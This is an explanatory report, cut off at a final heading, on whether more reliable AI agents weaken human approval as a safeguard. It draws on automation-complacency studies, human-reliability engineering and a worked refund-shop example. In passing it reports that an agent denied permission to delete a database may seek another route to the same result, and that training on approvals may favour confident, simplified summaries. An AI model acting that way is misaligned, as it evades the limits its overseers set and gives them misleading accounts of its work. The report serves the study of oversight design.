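# Does high AI reliability make human-in-the-loop oversight a weak safety design? Arguments and evidence

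## What human-in-the-loop oversight is and the case against relying on it

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that a person must review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist confirms an AI's reading of a scan before it enters the patient's record, or a programmer confirms that a coding assistant may delete a file. Companies use it as a safeguard, and some laws require it, on the reasoning that the AI will sometimes be wrong and a person will notice. Almost all the industry practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that it is the current default, though many expected to loosen it as they gained confidence in the systems.

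Critics argue that this safeguard weakens as the AI improves. The argument predates modern AI, and it depends on where in the process the person is placed.

### Three ways to supervise a machine

Suppose a small online shop uses an AI agent (an AI system that acts through other software) to answer customers' emails and pay refunds. The owner could require approval before each action, so that the agent proposes a refund and no money moves until the owner clicks "approve". Under live monitoring, the agent pays refunds by itself while the owner watches a running list and can stop it. Under review afterwards, the owner checks the week's refunds on Friday and tries to recover any that were paid by mistake.

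Specialists often describe a person who approves an AI's actions as "in the loop" and one who monitors them live as "on the loop". Names for the loosest arrangement vary, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for a person who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. According to the same work, approval gives the strongest control but is slow, and it becomes rubber-stamping when volume is high. Reviewing overall performance can handle high volume but reveals harm to individual customers late. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) also count work done before the agent starts, such as setting its task and permissions, as oversight, and they point out that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done.

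Many writers use "human in the loop" for all of this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this loose usage to three traditions that have merged: aviation, where the person prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack; and machine learning, where the person's corrections help to train the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says the field lacks a shared understanding of oversight, and defines it as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks.

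Few agents ask permission for every action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions, such as sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of designs for agents that work in repeated cycles. It found that 36% of the designs included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive or financial, or that affected live or outside systems.

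Three rates help in judging any of these arrangements. The error rate is the share of the agent's proposed refunds that are wrong. The owner's catch rate is the share of those wrong refunds that the owner notices and stops. The wrong-override rate is the share of correct refunds that the owner mistakenly blocks.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. An owner who approves a month of refunds without reading the emails is complacent if the agent makes costly mistakes, but not if it makes one trivial mistake a year. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation even though other available evidence shows it is wrong. An owner shows this bias by reading that a customer wants an exchange but approving a refund because the agent proposed it. The term also covers missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

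### Bainbridge's argument from 1983

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case against relying on human oversight in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. In these plants, an automatic controller ran the process and a human operator stood by to handle abnormal conditions.

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it fails.

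Operators need practice to take over a process well, and they lose it when they only monitor. An operator who once ran the process smoothly by hand loses the fine timing after a long spell of watching, and may make the process swing above and below its target. The operator then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge also fades without use, because people recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before taking control to get a feel for the plant, whereas someone who has to step in suddenly acts on very little information. Something is probably already wrong with the plant when a human has to take over, so controlling it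 takes more skill than ordinary running does.

Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators do not closely watch equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

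The company installed the controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check it. Even a fully attentive operator cannot verify in real time a computer that weighs more factors and works faster, and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called the monitor's task "impossible" when the company turned to the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

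Reliability makes matters worse by reducing operators' practice. Frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice at thinking about the process and controlling it, but operators in the most successful plants get almost none, so those plants may need to spend the most on training. Bainbridge did not conclude that plants should remove operators, and proposed remedies that included a period of hands-on control in each shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown where that is simple and inexpensive. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and held that nobody should build the plant if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

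The paper reasons from scattered studies and does not measure how much oversight declines. Part of its argument is specific to continuous control, whereas the shop owner has no process to steady by hand and a refund can usually wait. The points about attention and knowledge apply more easily to approving an AI's work. The argument also leaves people necessary. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) summarises it as the claim that a more advanced control system makes the operator's contribution more crucial. It also argues that systems work at all largely because people improvise where the design falls short.

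### The claim about today's AI

Mica Endsley, who studies how operators keep track of what a system is doing, described an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017): as a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its operators know less about the situation and are less likely to be able to take over. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists complacency, excessive trust and boredom among the causes and reports that all of them worsen as the automation improves.

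Applied to an AI agent, the claim is a chain:

1. The AI errs less. The shop's agent goes from one wrong refund in 20 to one in 1,000.
2. The owner looks less. Weeks pass in which every proposal is fine, and attention drifts.
3. The owner has less reason to look. Reading each email takes as long as it ever did and hardly ever turns up a mistake.
4. The owner's skill fades. Someone who no longer deals with complaints forgets what a dishonest one looks like.
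5. The remaining errors pass, now with the owner's approval attached.

Passi and Singh write that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and failures are harder to notice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) puts more weight on the loss of skill than on inattention. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually gets worse at noticing what a draft has left out. The article also points to how quickly AI has improved. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best GPT-4 result was 39% in late 2023, and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%, compared with about 65% for human experts.

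Each link is a separate claim about people, and each could be false or weak. Drifting attention and a lack of reason to look call for different remedies. Shorter sessions or a good alarm might help an owner who means to read every email but whose mind wanders. A training day won't change the behavior of an owner who has concluded that reading them isn't worth the effort, and that owner may be right. The last link holds only if an attentive, skilled owner would have caught the errors that remain. If nobody could spot the agent's rare mistakes from the email, inattention isn't the reason the check fails to stop them.

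### Four positions on what to do

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues for relying on safeguards other than human approval. Human approval "isn't necessarily the gold standard", Brandwine told *The Register*, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. The argument rests on "normalization of deviance", in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal. For example, a new emergency room nurse responds to every alarm at first, stops responding after weeks of false ones, and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to decline similarly, from doing a good job to an okay job to a poor one. This argument is about repetition without consequences, and a more accurate AI strengthens it because more of the requests turn out to have been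 harmless.

Amazon's alternative has several layers. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and narrower permissions apply to each task. Logs record which agent acted on whose behalf, and the person who deployed the agent is responsible for any damage. Because this responsibility is assigned after an outage, prevention depends on the rules and permissions. But Brandwine says that an agent without permission to delete a database may look for another way to get the same result, and that explaining to it why the action would do harm works much better than just refusing.

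Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, observes that Amazon has a commercial interest in criticizing this oversight, since it sells the means to run agents at scale and human approval slows them down. Amazon also still uses human review in its own work. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* recounts that the company added reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents that internal documents tied to AI-assisted code changes. Amazon maintained that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. These reviews can coexist with Amazon's criticism, because examining a finished change is a different task from clicking through an agent's requests all afternoon.

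Mitchell and colleagues argue that human oversight fails as developers now design it, but that better design could fix it. They summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue a goal while monitoring an agent that produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. They tire and approve by habit, and long reliance on the agent weakens the judgement they need to oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which users will approve even more readily.

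Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies for both the developers who build agents and the organisations that use them. Developers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's, or group related actions so that people can judge them together. Organisations could plant known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, rotate staff, schedule regular work without the AI, and bar anyone who gains from approval from reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to curb their reliance on AI.

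Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan unfolds. This is convincing for long plans but less so for the shop, where a proposed refund beside the customer's email is about as easy to judge as a search result. They partly agree with those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but answer that people seldom read explanations closely and that a wrong one can mislead. They also reject the hope that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated such systems and because raters' fatigue affects systems trained on their ratings. However, some of the evidence on agents in their position paper consists of self-reports and early studies,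 and the paper leaves much of the testing of its remedies to future research.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a clear case for keeping human approval of high-stakes actions. It accepts that people cannot approve every step of a long task, and asks for human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Operators may relax the approvals as an agent demonstrates reliability. In the shop, refunds under €50 would go out automatically and the owner would see only the large ones. This takes less of the owner's attention, which answers much of Brandwine's complaint. It does less to address Bainbridge's point about current knowledge, since an owner who sees one refund in 200 has little recent knowledge to judge it with.

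Finally, in some tasks the human may make the result worse. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that human bias and error can amplify risk, although it still considers human involvement important where wrong decisions could do serious harm, as in healthcare or policing. Neither proposes removing people in general. The worry applies where the wrong-override rate is high compared with the AI's error rate, for instance if the shop's owner distrusts customers and refuses refunds they are due.

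### Total risk, the human's contribution and the worst failures

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because their holders are often answering different questions. One question is whether total risk rises as the AI improves and the checking weakens. It can fall. Suppose the shop's old agent proposed 50 wrong refunds a month and the owner caught 40, so 10 went out. A better agent proposes 5 and the owner, now inattentive, catches 1, so 4 go out.

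Human review helps only if it produces better results than letting the same agent run alone. The owner used to prevent 40 wrong refunds a month and now prevents 1. If the owner also blocks a couple of correct refunds, the check may do more harm than good.

Neither calculation shows whether the owner would stop a payment that could ruin the business, such as a transfer of the whole account balance to a fraudster. The owner could be much more likely to catch that payment than an ordinary slip, because the sum stands out, or much less likely, because the fraudster has made the request look routine.

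## How much safety a human check adds at different error rates

A short formula gives the share of an AI's outputs that are still wrong after a person has reviewed them. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the reviewer's catch rate and f the reviewer's wrong-override rate. Then

R = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The term e(1 − d) covers cases where the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it, and (1 − e)f covers cases where the AI's output is right and the reviewer makes it wrong. The formula assumes that every error the reviewer catches gets fixed. That is true when the owner stops a mistaken refund, but not when an editor replaces one wrong figure with another.

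Suppose an AI gets 5% of its outputs wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors and never spoils a correct output. Out of 10,000 outputs, 500 are wrong and the reviewer catches 400, so 100 errors get through and R is 1%. The developers then cut the error rate to 0.5%, and the reviewer, who now rarely finds an error, catches only 10% of them. The reviewer catches 5 of the 50 errors, so 45 get through and R is 0.45%. As with the shop's two refund agents, total risk has fallen even though the reviewer now adds almost no safety. Without the reviewer, R would be only slightly higher, at 0.5%.

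R is a rate, though, and a company may give a more reliable system more work, so the number of errors can rise even as R falls. If the improved AI produces 100,000 outputs instead of 10,000, the company releases 450 wrong ones, compared with 100 before.

### When total risk rises

Suppose an improvement divides the AI's error rate by k. With f still at zero, more errors get through than before only if

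1 − d (after) > k × (1 − d (before))

Risk rises only if the reviewer's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate shrinks. If a careful reviewer catches 95% of errors and the AI's error rate falls tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, the reviewer's miss rate would have to rise from 5% to more than 50% for risk to increase. At exactly 50%, risk (R) is 0.25%, the same as before the AI improved.

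The table gives the catch rate below which total risk rises, for several starting points.

| Old catch rate | AI errs half as often | 5 times less often | 10 times less often | 100 times less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | cannot rise | cannot rise | cannot rise | cannot rise |
| 80% | 60% | cannot rise | cannot rise | cannot rise |
| 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | cannot rise |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | cannot rise |

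Many cells are marked "cannot rise" because a reviewer can miss at most 100% of the errors. If the reviewer used to catch 80% of errors and the AI now makes one-fifth as many, no more errors get through than before, even if the reviewer stops checking altogether. The claim that better AI makes the whole system more dangerous is therefore most plausible where the old check was excellent or the AI has improved only a little.

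A catch rate can also fall sharply without any change in the reviewer. Suppose 400 of the original 500 errors were obvious and the reviewer caught them all, while the other 100 were subtle and the reviewer caught none. The developers then eliminate every obvious error and half of the subtle ones. The catch rate falls from 80% to zero even though the reviewer reads as carefully as before, so telling the reviewer to pay more attention would not help.

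### When the reviewer makes things worse

Without any review, the share of wrong outputs is simply e. Review removes ed of them and adds (1 − e)f new ones, so it does net harm when

(1 − e)f > ed

If the AI has an error rate of 0.5% and the reviewer catches 50% of errors, the reviewer stops 25 errors in every 10,000 outputs. Wrongly overriding 25 of the 9,950 correct outputs cancels that benefit, so a wrong-override rate above about 0.25%, or one correct output in 400, makes the review harmful. For the older AI, with an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 80%, the reviewer could wrongly override up to one correct output in 24 before doing net harm. A reviewer accurate enough to supervise the old system may therefore make too many mistakes to supervise the new one.

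Equivalently, review helps as long as more than half of the reviewer's interventions are right. A manager can estimate that share from a log of past overrides, without knowing e or d, if someone later determines whether each override was right.

A more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but usually also blocks more correct outputs. Automatic alerts have the same trade-off. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots perform a steering task while watching a traffic display that warned them of possible collisions. In one experiment, the alert flagged 36 of 46 real conflicts and 10 of 34 harmless encounters. In another, a more sensitive version flagged 42 of the 46 conflicts but also 16 of the 34 harmless encounters.

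Catching six more conflicts in exchange for six more false alarms is a good trade when over half of the encounters are dangerous, but the same alert rates make for a very bad trade when errors are rare. If an AI errs 0.5% of the time, a reviewer with the first alert's rates would stop 39 of the 50 errors in 10,000 outputs but also block roughly 2,900 correct ones.

Wickens and Colcombe also summarise earlier research on people working with imperfect automation. When the automation was more reliable than the person, the two together did better than the person alone, but worse than if the person had always followed the automation, which suggests that people overrule good automation too often. When its reliability dropped below roughly 75%, people sometimes kept depending on it even though they would have done better to ignore it.

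So far a missed error and a wrong override have counted the same, and they rarely cost the same. If M is the cost of a missed error and W the cost of a wrong override, review pays for itself, before counting the reviewer's time, when

e × d × M > (1 − e) × f × W

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop €50, and wrongly refusing one costs €5 in apologies and delay. At an error rate of 0.5% and a catch rate of 50%, the owner can now refuse up to 2.5% of legitimate refunds before the review costs more than it saves. If a wrongly refused customer leaves and takes €500 of future business elsewhere, the limit falls to 0.025%, or one legitimate refund in 4,000. An owner who refuses 1% of legitimate refunds would therefore save the shop money in the first case but lose it money in the second.

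### Whether two checks multiply

Suppose an AI is wrong one time in 20, and a person doing the same task alone is also wrong one time in 20. Multiplying these rates to conclude that both will be wrong one time in 400 is valid only if their failures are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to fail on the cases the AI gets wrong than on any other case.

This assumption fails when the same requests are hard for both the AI and the owner, even if neither influences the other. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 refund requests are hard to judge because they come with well-forged receipts. The AI and the owner each misjudge 41% of the hard requests and 1% of the easy ones, so each is wrong 5% of the time overall. The AI gets 410 hard requests wrong, and the owner gets about 168 of those wrong too. They share about one more mistake among the easy requests. Both are therefore wrong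 on about 169 requests, whereas multiplying their overall error rates would have predicted 25. The owner catches about 66% of the AI's errors, rather than the 95% that the owner's overall accuracy suggests.

A human check adds even less safety when the agent influences what the reviewer sees. If the approval screen shows only the agent's own summary, and the agent has overlooked the customer's second email, the owner's catch rate for that kind of error is zero, however carefully they read.

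Dependence can also raise the catch rate. An owner who knows the regular customers may be most accurate on the requests that confuse the AI, and would then catch more of the AI's errors than their general accuracy predicts. The strongest reason to use a person as the second check, rather than another copy of the same model, is that the person may know things the model doesn't. This benefit shrinks if the person starts to rely on the model for information. The d in the formula therefore has to be estimated from the AI's own errors, because a reviewer's success at spotting other people's mistakes may not predict it well.

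### How safety engineers credit human checks

In the draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Swain and Guttmann estimated how often one worker would miss another's mistake. Their method is known as the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

| Kind of check | Estimated chance of missing an error |
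|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| One-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check, such as taking a separate measurement | 1% |
| A second person checking the same routine work | 50% |

The figures are less precise than they look. Swain and Guttmann wrote that they had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They kept the 10% from an earlier reactor safety study because they found no data to justify changing it. They halved it for unusual checks that make people more alert and doubled it for checks without written materials. Their range for the basic figure was 5% to 50%. They supported these estimates with their experience in weapons production and with studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did worse when they watched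 passively, when they looked for several kinds of defect at once, and when 1% or fewer of the items were defective.

An AI with an error rate of 0.5% falls in that last range. A designer who assumes the standard 90% catch rate would expect 0.05% of outputs to stay wrong. With a catch rate of 30%, at one end of the range in the inspection studies, 0.35% stay wrong, seven times as many. The estimates also apply only to things a checker can see directly without interpreting them, such as whether a valve is open. Judging whether a contract clause protects the client, or whether a code change is safe, is harder, so checkers probably miss more than 10% of errors in much AI review.

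Swain and Guttmann described a form of dependence in which a checker who believes an operator is reliable expects to find the work correct, and often misses even an error in plain view. They were writing about people checking people, but the effect depends only on the checker's belief that the operator is reliable. On this account, a more reliable AI lowers its reviewer's catch rate because the reviewer trusts it more. They thought the opposite could also happen, since someone checking a novice may take extra care.

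Adding reviewers helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If two independent checkers each missed 10% of errors, together they would miss 1%. Swain and Guttmann assumed that the second would miss half of what the first had missed, which leaves 5%, and they advised assuming no further benefit from a third checker of routine work. They argued that later checkers expect to find nothing and may regard the job as make-work. In an experiment they cited, electronics inspectors found 45% of defects on the first inspection, about 15 percentage points more on each of the next two, and essentially nothing new after the sixth. The first two inspections found about 60% of defects, whereas equally skilled and fully independent inspectors would have found about 70%. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected repeated checks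 to find less in everyday plant work.

All these estimates assume that the check takes place. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct tightness for a part, then watch over the assembler's shoulder as the assembler tightened it with a metered wrench. In practice, the assembler called over an inspector who was a friend, and the inspector asked the assembler what the value should be. The assembler then watched the inspector instead of the meter until the inspector said it was fine. Swain and Guttmann judged that the result was no better than one person working unchecked. An analyst who made the usual assumption that the check would catch 90% of errors would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of ten. The procedure still produced a signature, so a company that only counted approvals would have seen nothing wrong.

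Swain and Guttmann nevertheless defended human checks against the objection that people work carelessly when they know someone will check them. If the checker misses only 10% of errors, carelessness would have to make the worker's error rate ten times higher before the check did more harm than good, and they knew of no such case in the kind of work they covered. This defence depends on a good checker, because if the reviewer catches only 10% of errors, an 11% rise in the AI's error rate cancels the benefit. A developer who expects a human to review the output could cause a rise of that size by testing a little less thoroughly.

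Chemical plants and refineries use a similar figure for operators who respond to alarms. In a layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, engineers estimate how often an event that could start an accident occurs, then reduce that estimate for each safeguard that works independently of the cause and the other safeguards. They count these reductions in credits, and one credit usually means a tenfold reduction. If a tank would otherwise overflow once in ten years, an alarm and an operator who closes the valve might reduce that to once in a hundred years.

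*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (2020), guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, classes an alarm with an operator response as "low integrity" if the company claims it reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that claims a larger reduction must treat the arrangement as a safety instrumented system, a category that also includes automatic shutdowns, and meet the engineering standard for such systems. The standard allows an operator to form part of such a system, so a company can claim more than a tenfold reduction, but it has to do much more to justify the claim.

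*Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* presents a tool for deciding whether an operator's response deserves even one credit. It accounts for the time the operator needs to decide and act, and does not cover claims of two credits. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, notes that companies commonly claim the credit and asks whether they do enough to ensure that the response has a 90% chance of success. The instrument and the alarm must work too. If faulty equipment defeats the response 4% of the time, the operator can fail only about 6% of the time before the claim is false.

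These figures are planning conventions and don't show that people fail exactly one time in ten. HSE expressly leaves open what reliability a company should assign to its operators. Industries with long experience of accidents have been cautious about how much they rely on a human check. They assume that a trained person with a clear signal and a known response reduces risk by about a factor of ten, and they ask for much more evidence before assuming a larger reduction.

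Approving an AI's work is usually harder than answering an alarm. An alarm signals that something is probably wrong, and the operator's response is planned in advance. An approval prompt looks the same whether the proposed action is sensible or disastrous, so the reviewer has to discover the problem before responding. A designer who claims the same factor of ten for a human approver should have to show that the approver achieves it.

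### Rare disasters

A single error rate gives a small mistake the same weight as a disaster. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly refunds €50 in one case out of 200 and sends €500,000 to a fraudster in one case out of a million. Over 10,000 refunds, the expected loss is €2,500 from the small mistakes and €5,000 from the disaster, although the disaster will almost certainly not happen in that time. An owner who catches 10% of the small mistakes and 90% of the disasters saves an expected €4,750. An owner who catches 80% of the small mistakes and none of the disasters saves an expected €2,000, despite an overall catch rate about eight times higher.

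In practice nobody would know that the disaster's probability was one in a million, and a good record could not establish it. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n. A higher failure rate would make a clean record less than 5% likely, so n trials without a failure support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is the rule of three.

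By the rule of three, 10,000 refunds without a disaster let the owner rule out a disaster rate above about one in 3,300. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million would take three million such refunds, or about 41 years at 200 a day. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but developers replace their models and fraudsters change their methods. NASA had flown the space shuttle 24 times without losing one before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. Those flights could rule out only failure rates above about one in eight.

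The rule gives only an upper limit, so the shop's agent may be far safer than one disaster in 3,300, but its record isn't enough to prove that. Where a single failure would be unacceptable, this uncertainty is a reason for a second barrier that does not depend on the AI being as good as it seems.

An owner who has approved 10,000 harmless refunds has never faced a fraudulent transfer, so their record is no evidence that they would stop one. The rule of three also applies to reviewers, but the trials have to be real disasters or realistic drills. Catching all of 30 planted frauds supports a miss rate below about 10%, which is roughly the standard engineering credit for a human check. Supporting a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 planted frauds with no misses. Even realistic drills can only include frauds that their designers have thought of.

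If the owner passed those 30 drills and the owner's failures were independent of the agent's, the two clean records together would support a disaster rate below roughly one in 33,000. That rate would be a real improvement, but still about 30 times the one-in-a-million target. A limit in the bank's software that rejects any transfer over €1,000 could be more effective at preventing this particular disaster, as long as the agent cannot change the limit or split the payment. The limit would not stop a fraud made up of many small refunds, which an observant owner might notice.

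## Why people miss the rare failures of a reliable system

An owner who knows exactly what a bad refund looks like can still let one through. A busy owner may never look at the agent's proposal. An owner who does look may stop reading sooner, or want stronger evidence before refusing, because bad refunds are rare. Psychologists who study automation have mostly investigated the failure to look, while those who study visual search have investigated how rarity affects people who are looking.

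### Complacency and competing work

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people worked on a PC flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 82% of the malfunctions the system missed when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to monitor, they caught nearly all the malfunctions the system missed, whether or not its reliability changed.

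Participants evidently could see the failures but missed them because they were attending to other work. This is reasonable up to a point. If a machine does one of someone's three tasks fairly well, that person will tend to spend time on the other two. The shop's owner is in the same position when approving refunds while packing parcels and answering the phone.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment, with 24 people, in more detail. Participants watched four gauges, and a pointer drifted out of its normal range 16 times every ten minutes. If the automation detected the drift, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drift and press a key. The automation caught 14 of the 16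 malfunctions at high reliability and 9 at low reliability. The researchers warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also told them to focus on steering and fuel.

The 1993 experiment doesn't show that more reliable automation makes people more complacent, though people often cite it as proof. The difference between constant high reliability and constant low reliability was not statistically significant. The 1992 version had the same result, which surprised the researchers, but it had too few people in each group to rule out a real difference. In that version, the groups with alternating reliability saw about as many failures overall as the constant groups did, so the number of failures cannot explain why they monitored so much better. The researchers' explanation was that people settle early on an opinion of a device that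 always behaves the same way, then stop revising that opinion.

For the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the researchers switched off the automation to simulate a complete breakdown, leaving everything else unchanged. People used to constant reliability began catching more malfunctions, but they still caught fewer than those used to changing reliability. This gives an owner less reason to expect to notice if the agent stops working altogether.

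*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. Eye-tracking measures attention more directly than counting missed failures does. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012), engineering students used the same kind of flight simulation with an alarm that caught between 69% and 94% of malfunctions, depending on their group. Students with the two most reliable alarms looked relatively little at the gauges and more at the steering display. Students with the least reliable alarm looked at the gauges about as much as a group with no alarm.

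### Whether higher reliability lowers the catch rate

The same experiment measured how many of the alarm's failures the students caught. Each group had 13 students, and each student faced 48 malfunctions, so the published percentages can be converted into counts.

| Alarm's reliability | Malfunctions the alarm missed | Of these, caught by students | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 195 | 146 (75%) | 49 |
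| 75% | 156 | 110 (71%) | 46 |
| 88% | 78 | 45 (58%) | 33 |
| 94% | 39 | 20 (51%) | 19 |

The share of failures that students caught fell steadily as the alarm improved, as critics of human oversight would predict. But the differences were not statistically significant, partly because each student with the best alarm had only three failures to catch. Students with the best alarm also missed fewer malfunctions in total than those with the worst, because the best alarm made only a fifth as many mistakes.

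Other experiments found clearer effects. May and colleagues (1993) found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though even then they did worse than people doing the job by hand. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) also linked complacency to high reliability, particularly when nobody had explained to participants why the automation behaved as it did.

An automatic system that misses malfunctions several times in ten minutes fails often, and an AI that was wrong that often would seem poor today. Researchers have therefore also tested systems that fail only once. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and in part of the research they had a single automation failure to find over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability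 severely impaired monitoring. Participants also monitored less well as they gained experience with the system, and did worse on more demanding displays. Their trust rose with the system's reliability, and their monitoring declined as their trust rose. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that seems to describe the same two studies, adds that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored less well.

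This can happen after only twenty minutes of flawless automation. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) also used one failure per person, and varied when it occurred in a half-hour session. More people caught it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both on a simple monitoring task and on a complex one combined with other work, and the effect was much the same in both cases. People who did the complex task by itself caught the failure equally often early and late.

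*Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) tested conditions closer to supervising a very accurate AI. For 40 minutes, 73 people monitored three automated search feeds that made only two mistakes. The automation failed to report one target and reported another that wasn't there. Only 34% of participants noticed the missed target, while 67% noticed the false report. A false report gives the person something to inspect, but nothing draws attention to an omission. In the shop, the owner is more likely to spot a refund the agent shouldn't have proposed than a complaint it failed to pass on.

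Participants who overlooked a failure trusted the automation more afterwards, while those who noticed one trusted it less. An undetected failure looks like a success to the person who missed it, so it gives them more reason to think they don't need to pay attention. The experiment had no group with less reliable automation, so it cannot show how many people would have caught the same failures in a worse system.

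Two experiments went against the general pattern. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people watch three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants detected failures about equally well at each level of reliability, and eye-tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the displays. They detected fewer failures under a high workload, and overlooked the automation's omissions about 2.5 times as often as its false reports. The researchers concluded that people form one level of trust for the whole system. If so, this result doesn't contradict the experiments that gave each person a single level of reliability, but an owner who uses one excellent agent and one mediocre one may watch both equally.

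*A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) is the other exception. Forty students watched 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours, looking for pairs at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half of them had a computer that pointed out such pairs but failed to do so twice, once early and once near the end. These students caught 35 of the 40 failures (two per student), and the students without a computer caught 36 of the same 40 events. The researchers had expected the students with the computer to rely on it and miss more. Those students were slower to notice the first failure (28 seconds against 14), but the difference at the second failure was small and not statistically significant.

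Thackray and Touchstone's students had no steering or fuel to manage, so the result fits the 1993 finding that people monitor well when monitoring is all they do. The researchers suggested another reason, which was that they had told the students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job, and students generally took these simulations seriously. They also warned that their experiment could not settle what happens with systems that fail extremely rarely. The result offers some encouragement to a company that gives reviewers no other duties and treats review as their real job, but most people who approve an AI agent's actions are trying to get something else done.

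### What rarity does to someone who is looking

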